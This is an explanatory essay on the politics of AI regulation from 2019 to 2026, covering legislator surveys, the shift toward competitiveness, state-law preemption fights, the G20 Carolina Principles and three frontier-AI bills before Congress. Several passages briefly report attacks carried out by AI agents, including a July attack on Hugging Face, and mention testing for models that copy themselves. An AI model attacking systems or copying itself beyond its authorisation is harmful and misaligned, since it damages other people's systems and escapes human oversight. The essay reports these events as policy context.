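The parties largely agreed that there was a problem. Sixty-five percent of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait. Seventy-three percent chose a statement calling AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over one calling its benefits for innovation tremendous and its risks manageable. Republicans were almost as likely as Democrats to choose the first statement.

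Sixty-seven percent of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted looser oversight. These percentages are based on only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans.

The four debates followed a similar pattern. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that politicians cooperate more easily while a problem is new and vague, and that they divide when someone connects it to an old quarrel or proposes a demanding rule. In Idaho in 2019, a bill on software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial met resistance when its supporters presented it as a remedy for racial bias. They dropped the requirement to show that the software was unbiased, kept the part that opened it to public inspection, and won unanimous support from the Republican-dominated legislature. Two years later, Colorado's legislature split along party lines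 when it passed a law on discrimination in insurers' use of AI. But the researchers looked only at bills that passed, so they may have missed other reasons why cooperation fails.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of members of Congress. Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers' views on AI, which covered 690 local officials and mostly concerned particular uses, such as self-driving cars. Anyone studying national legislators' views has to rely on their speeches, bills and votes, which legislators produce with an audience in mind.

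### The turn of 2025

The American government put competitiveness first from the week Donald Trump returned to office. In an order quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, he committed the country to "global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance", citing "economic competitiveness" as one reason.

Vice President JD Vance took this message to the Paris summit that February. He warned that strict rules would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations" and criticized "hand-wringing about safety". Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that Vance also objected to "ideological bias" in AI. Many Republicans suspected that "AI safety" was a polite name for left-wing social policy. Vance also argued that large companies asking for safety rules might be trying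 to protect themselves from smaller rivals. Competitiveness was his main reason for opposing strict rules, but he would have had the other two even if China had no AI industry.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's closing statement. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security, but it didn't cite competitiveness.

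The G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies, changed its tone in June 2025. In 2023 its members had agreed on a voluntary code for AI developers that included testing for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. Kraus found that their 2025 statement doesn't contain the word "safety". The only risks it discusses at any length are strain on power grids and the danger that some people and countries will miss out on the technology. The G7 gave prosperity as the reason, and much of the statement is about helping small companies adopt AI.

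A month later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The White House openly justified this position on grounds of competitiveness, by which it mostly meant developing and selling AI. The plan addresses some risks, but it says "too many" international efforts on AI governance have promoted burdensome regulation.

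Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, came closest to arguing that alarm itself does harm. In his first speech as minister, in June 2025, he said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that its economy could benefit from AI. He promised to protect people's data and privacy, but thought it would be hard for Canada to regulate alone when the United States and China didn't want constraints. His main concern was that Canadian companies were slow to use AI.

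Australia gave up a more definite plan. In September 2024 its government had proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, possibly through a dedicated AI law. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, urged ministers to pause the plan until they had checked existing laws for gaps. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. That December the government published a national AI plan that dropped the guardrails, relied on existing laws and funded a new AI safety institute. Ministers stressed investment and productivity, so the reason was again economic, but they didn't claim that Australia could win a race to build the best models.

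These governments used similar language for different aims. The United States wanted to stay ahead of China, while Canada and Australia, which don't build the leading models, worried more about adopting AI too slowly.

Kraus attributes much of the shift to American pressure, including tariff threats against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. But France had changed its position before Trump's election. In 2022 it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, and 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules on them. In between, French researchers had founded Mistral. One of its co-founders, former French digital minister Cédric O, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Having a national champion to protect gave the French government a particular reason to find the competitiveness argument persuasive.

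International statements on safety continued after the 2025 turn. In February 2026 the United States joined more than 80 countries, including China and Russia, in signing a nonbinding declaration at a summit in New Delhi. One of its seven themes was "secure and trusted AI", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes commitments on child safety and discussions of sharing incident reports at the meetings France hosted that summer.

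### State laws and the attempts to override them

American states kept legislating on AI throughout. Hatz and colleagues cite 191 state AI bills in 2023, of which 14 became law. The Institute for Family Studies counted about six times as many bills in 2025, an increase too large to be explained only by different definitions of an AI bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to an emerging consensus, in state bills and elsewhere, that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, even as the federal government opposed state rules.

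After the Senate voted down a ten-year freeze on state AI laws in July 2025, Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption of those laws to the annual defense bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an order in which he described the country as in a race with its adversaries. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025) and set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he still needs a court to strike it down or Congress to override it.

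In 2026 some members of Congress offered federal safety rules in return for preemption of state laws. The draft Great American AI Act would, for three years, have overridden state laws on developing AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It also included voluntary federal testing of models and mandatory disclosure of mass layoffs linked to AI. In July Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank concerned with AI risk, called the bill the best federal framework for frontier safety so far in *Congress Should Do Something*. But he thought the preemption so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good as written. The trade is difficult because people who want safety rules don't want to lose the state laws they already have, and companies have little reason to accept federal rules unless those state laws go.

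### The Carolina Principles

The Trump administration had more success abroad. On 2 September 2026, ministers from the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, endorsed an American text called the Carolina Principles at a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg report in The Star (2026), described the vote as unanimous and the principles as nonbinding. China and Russia agreed to them. Trump was due to present the text to the G20's leaders at his Florida golf club in December.

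According to The Star, the document calls on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The text, published as G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), contains no such clause and never mentions AI by name. It asks governments to do the following:

- Apply existing rules for each industry, "where appropriate".
- Limit new rules to problems that existing laws can't adequately address.
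- Consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", among other factors.
- Allow supervised trials with exemptions from some rules.

A country could sign these principles and still create an AI regulator if it decided that existing laws left a gap. The principles also call for "secure, reliable, trustworthy" technology and for building public trust. They are therefore weaker evidence of a worldwide turn against regulation than the headlines suggest. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) presents growth as the main reason for the principles. Because China had to sign them, they were unlikely to name beating China as their purpose.

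The agreement also hid some disagreements. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, said after the meeting that governments needed to prepare together for threats such as the recent attacks by AI agents. Curi (2026) reported that morning, in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, that the White House itself was divided over AI strategy. Sam Altman and Elon Musk took part in the event and supported the administration's hands-off approach. Ten days later, both agreed with Dario Amodei that AI development should slow down. They may have seen no conflict, since companies can slow down without regulation.

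### What the hacking incidents changed

Officials in Washington began to take AI's dangers more seriously in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. According to Bullock, the Trump administration had dismissed national security concerns for months before it changed its position. In June Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up cooperation with industry to find and fix software weaknesses. The export controls on Anthropic's models came the same month.

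In early August the administration reportedly completed a framework for frontier developers but didn't publish it. Officials called it voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues it is voluntary "in name only". The center is a liberal think tank that usually opposes Trump, but Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, also describes the administration's current approach as licensing in effect. If they are right, the government that has complained most about red tape adopted one of the strictest forms of AI regulation in response to what a model could do rather than to predictions of extinction.

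On 3 September, the day after the G20 meeting, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI responded to the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. In New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), they called the behavior of AI agents "a warning shot to us all". They had supported regulation for years, so the incidents gave them a new argument for it but did not change their view.

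The alarm about AI in mid-September brought together senators who agree on little else. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy, another Republican, was preparing a bill to require a "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. But senators told Stanciuc (2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) that they didn't expect any of the proposals to advance. In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but as of 17 September none had reached a vote of the full chamber (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

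The response to the attack is weak support for the claim that fear produces hasty laws. Two months after the attack, and a few days after colleagues of Jacob Coxon publicly backed his warning, Congress had passed no law in response. The White House moved faster, but through an accord without legal force. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

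Trump followed the accord with a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group was to consult consumers and religious organizations as well as AI companies. In December the group gave the companies until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, though the companies still choose the auditors themselves. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that control standards and reviews by the companies' boards were also scheduled for January.

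### Three proposals before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them in Transformer, a publication whose main funder worries about catastrophic risk. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

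- **FRONTIER Act.** Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, revised this House bill, which would rely on independent organizations to check models. It is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act.** Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would again do the checking. This is a full licensing system, so it carries the greatest risk of delaying finished products.
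- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would test models before even internal use. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, which in effect would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

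The SAFE AI Act, with its embedded evaluators and speed limits, is the closest to what Amodei asked for in November. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim calls that "a very, very long wait" given how quickly AI is advancing. The delay would also give companies more time to prepare, which matters to anyone worried about the cost of sudden rules.

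The FRONTIER Act shows how the bargaining changed during 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original bill in July with Trahan among its sponsors. It would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, and Obernolte said it would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's new version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte hasn't joined it, though the two are still talking. Jacobson and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the states, where agreement on the problem broke down in disputes over the remedy.

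None of the proposals is likely to pass in its present form. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Concern about China remains strong in Congress, but it doesn't always lead members to favor lighter rules. In the same week as the new proposals, members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang at hearings about Nvidia chips that had reached China through another company. They accused Nvidia of helping China. Huang, who had spent much of the year warning against alarm about AI, said he hadn't known the chips had gone there.

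### Officials and voters

Majorities of both parties' voters wanted government to regulate AI. So did majorities of both parties' local officials when researchers last surveyed them, in mid-2023. Republican voters and local officials therefore seem more willing to accept rules than the president they support. Since that survey, however, Republican voters have become less worried about AI, and nobody knows whether Republican officials have too.

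Voters and the White House differ most over China. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, competing with China came last of six goals for AI policy, while the Action Plan puts it first. Most voters also think AI is developing too fast, but only one of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act, directly limits how fast companies may improve their models. Transformer's own poll found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

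Politicians have been able to ignore these preferences because few voters rank AI among their most important issues. A representative who disagrees with most constituents about AI may lose fewer votes than one who disagrees with them about prices or health care.

The midterms were a poor test of that because the results mostly followed party lines. The campaigns better show what politicians think voters want. Candidates in both parties attacked data centers and the AI industry's money, and even the committees that favored light regulation often left AI out of their advertisements.

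Members of both parties have since argued that their colleagues should offer voters some protection. In December Nathaniel Moran, a Republican representative, wrote in Transformer's series on the 2028 election that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. He had earlier treated those worries as something to talk people out of. Trahan wrote in the same series that Democrats couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails voters were asking for.
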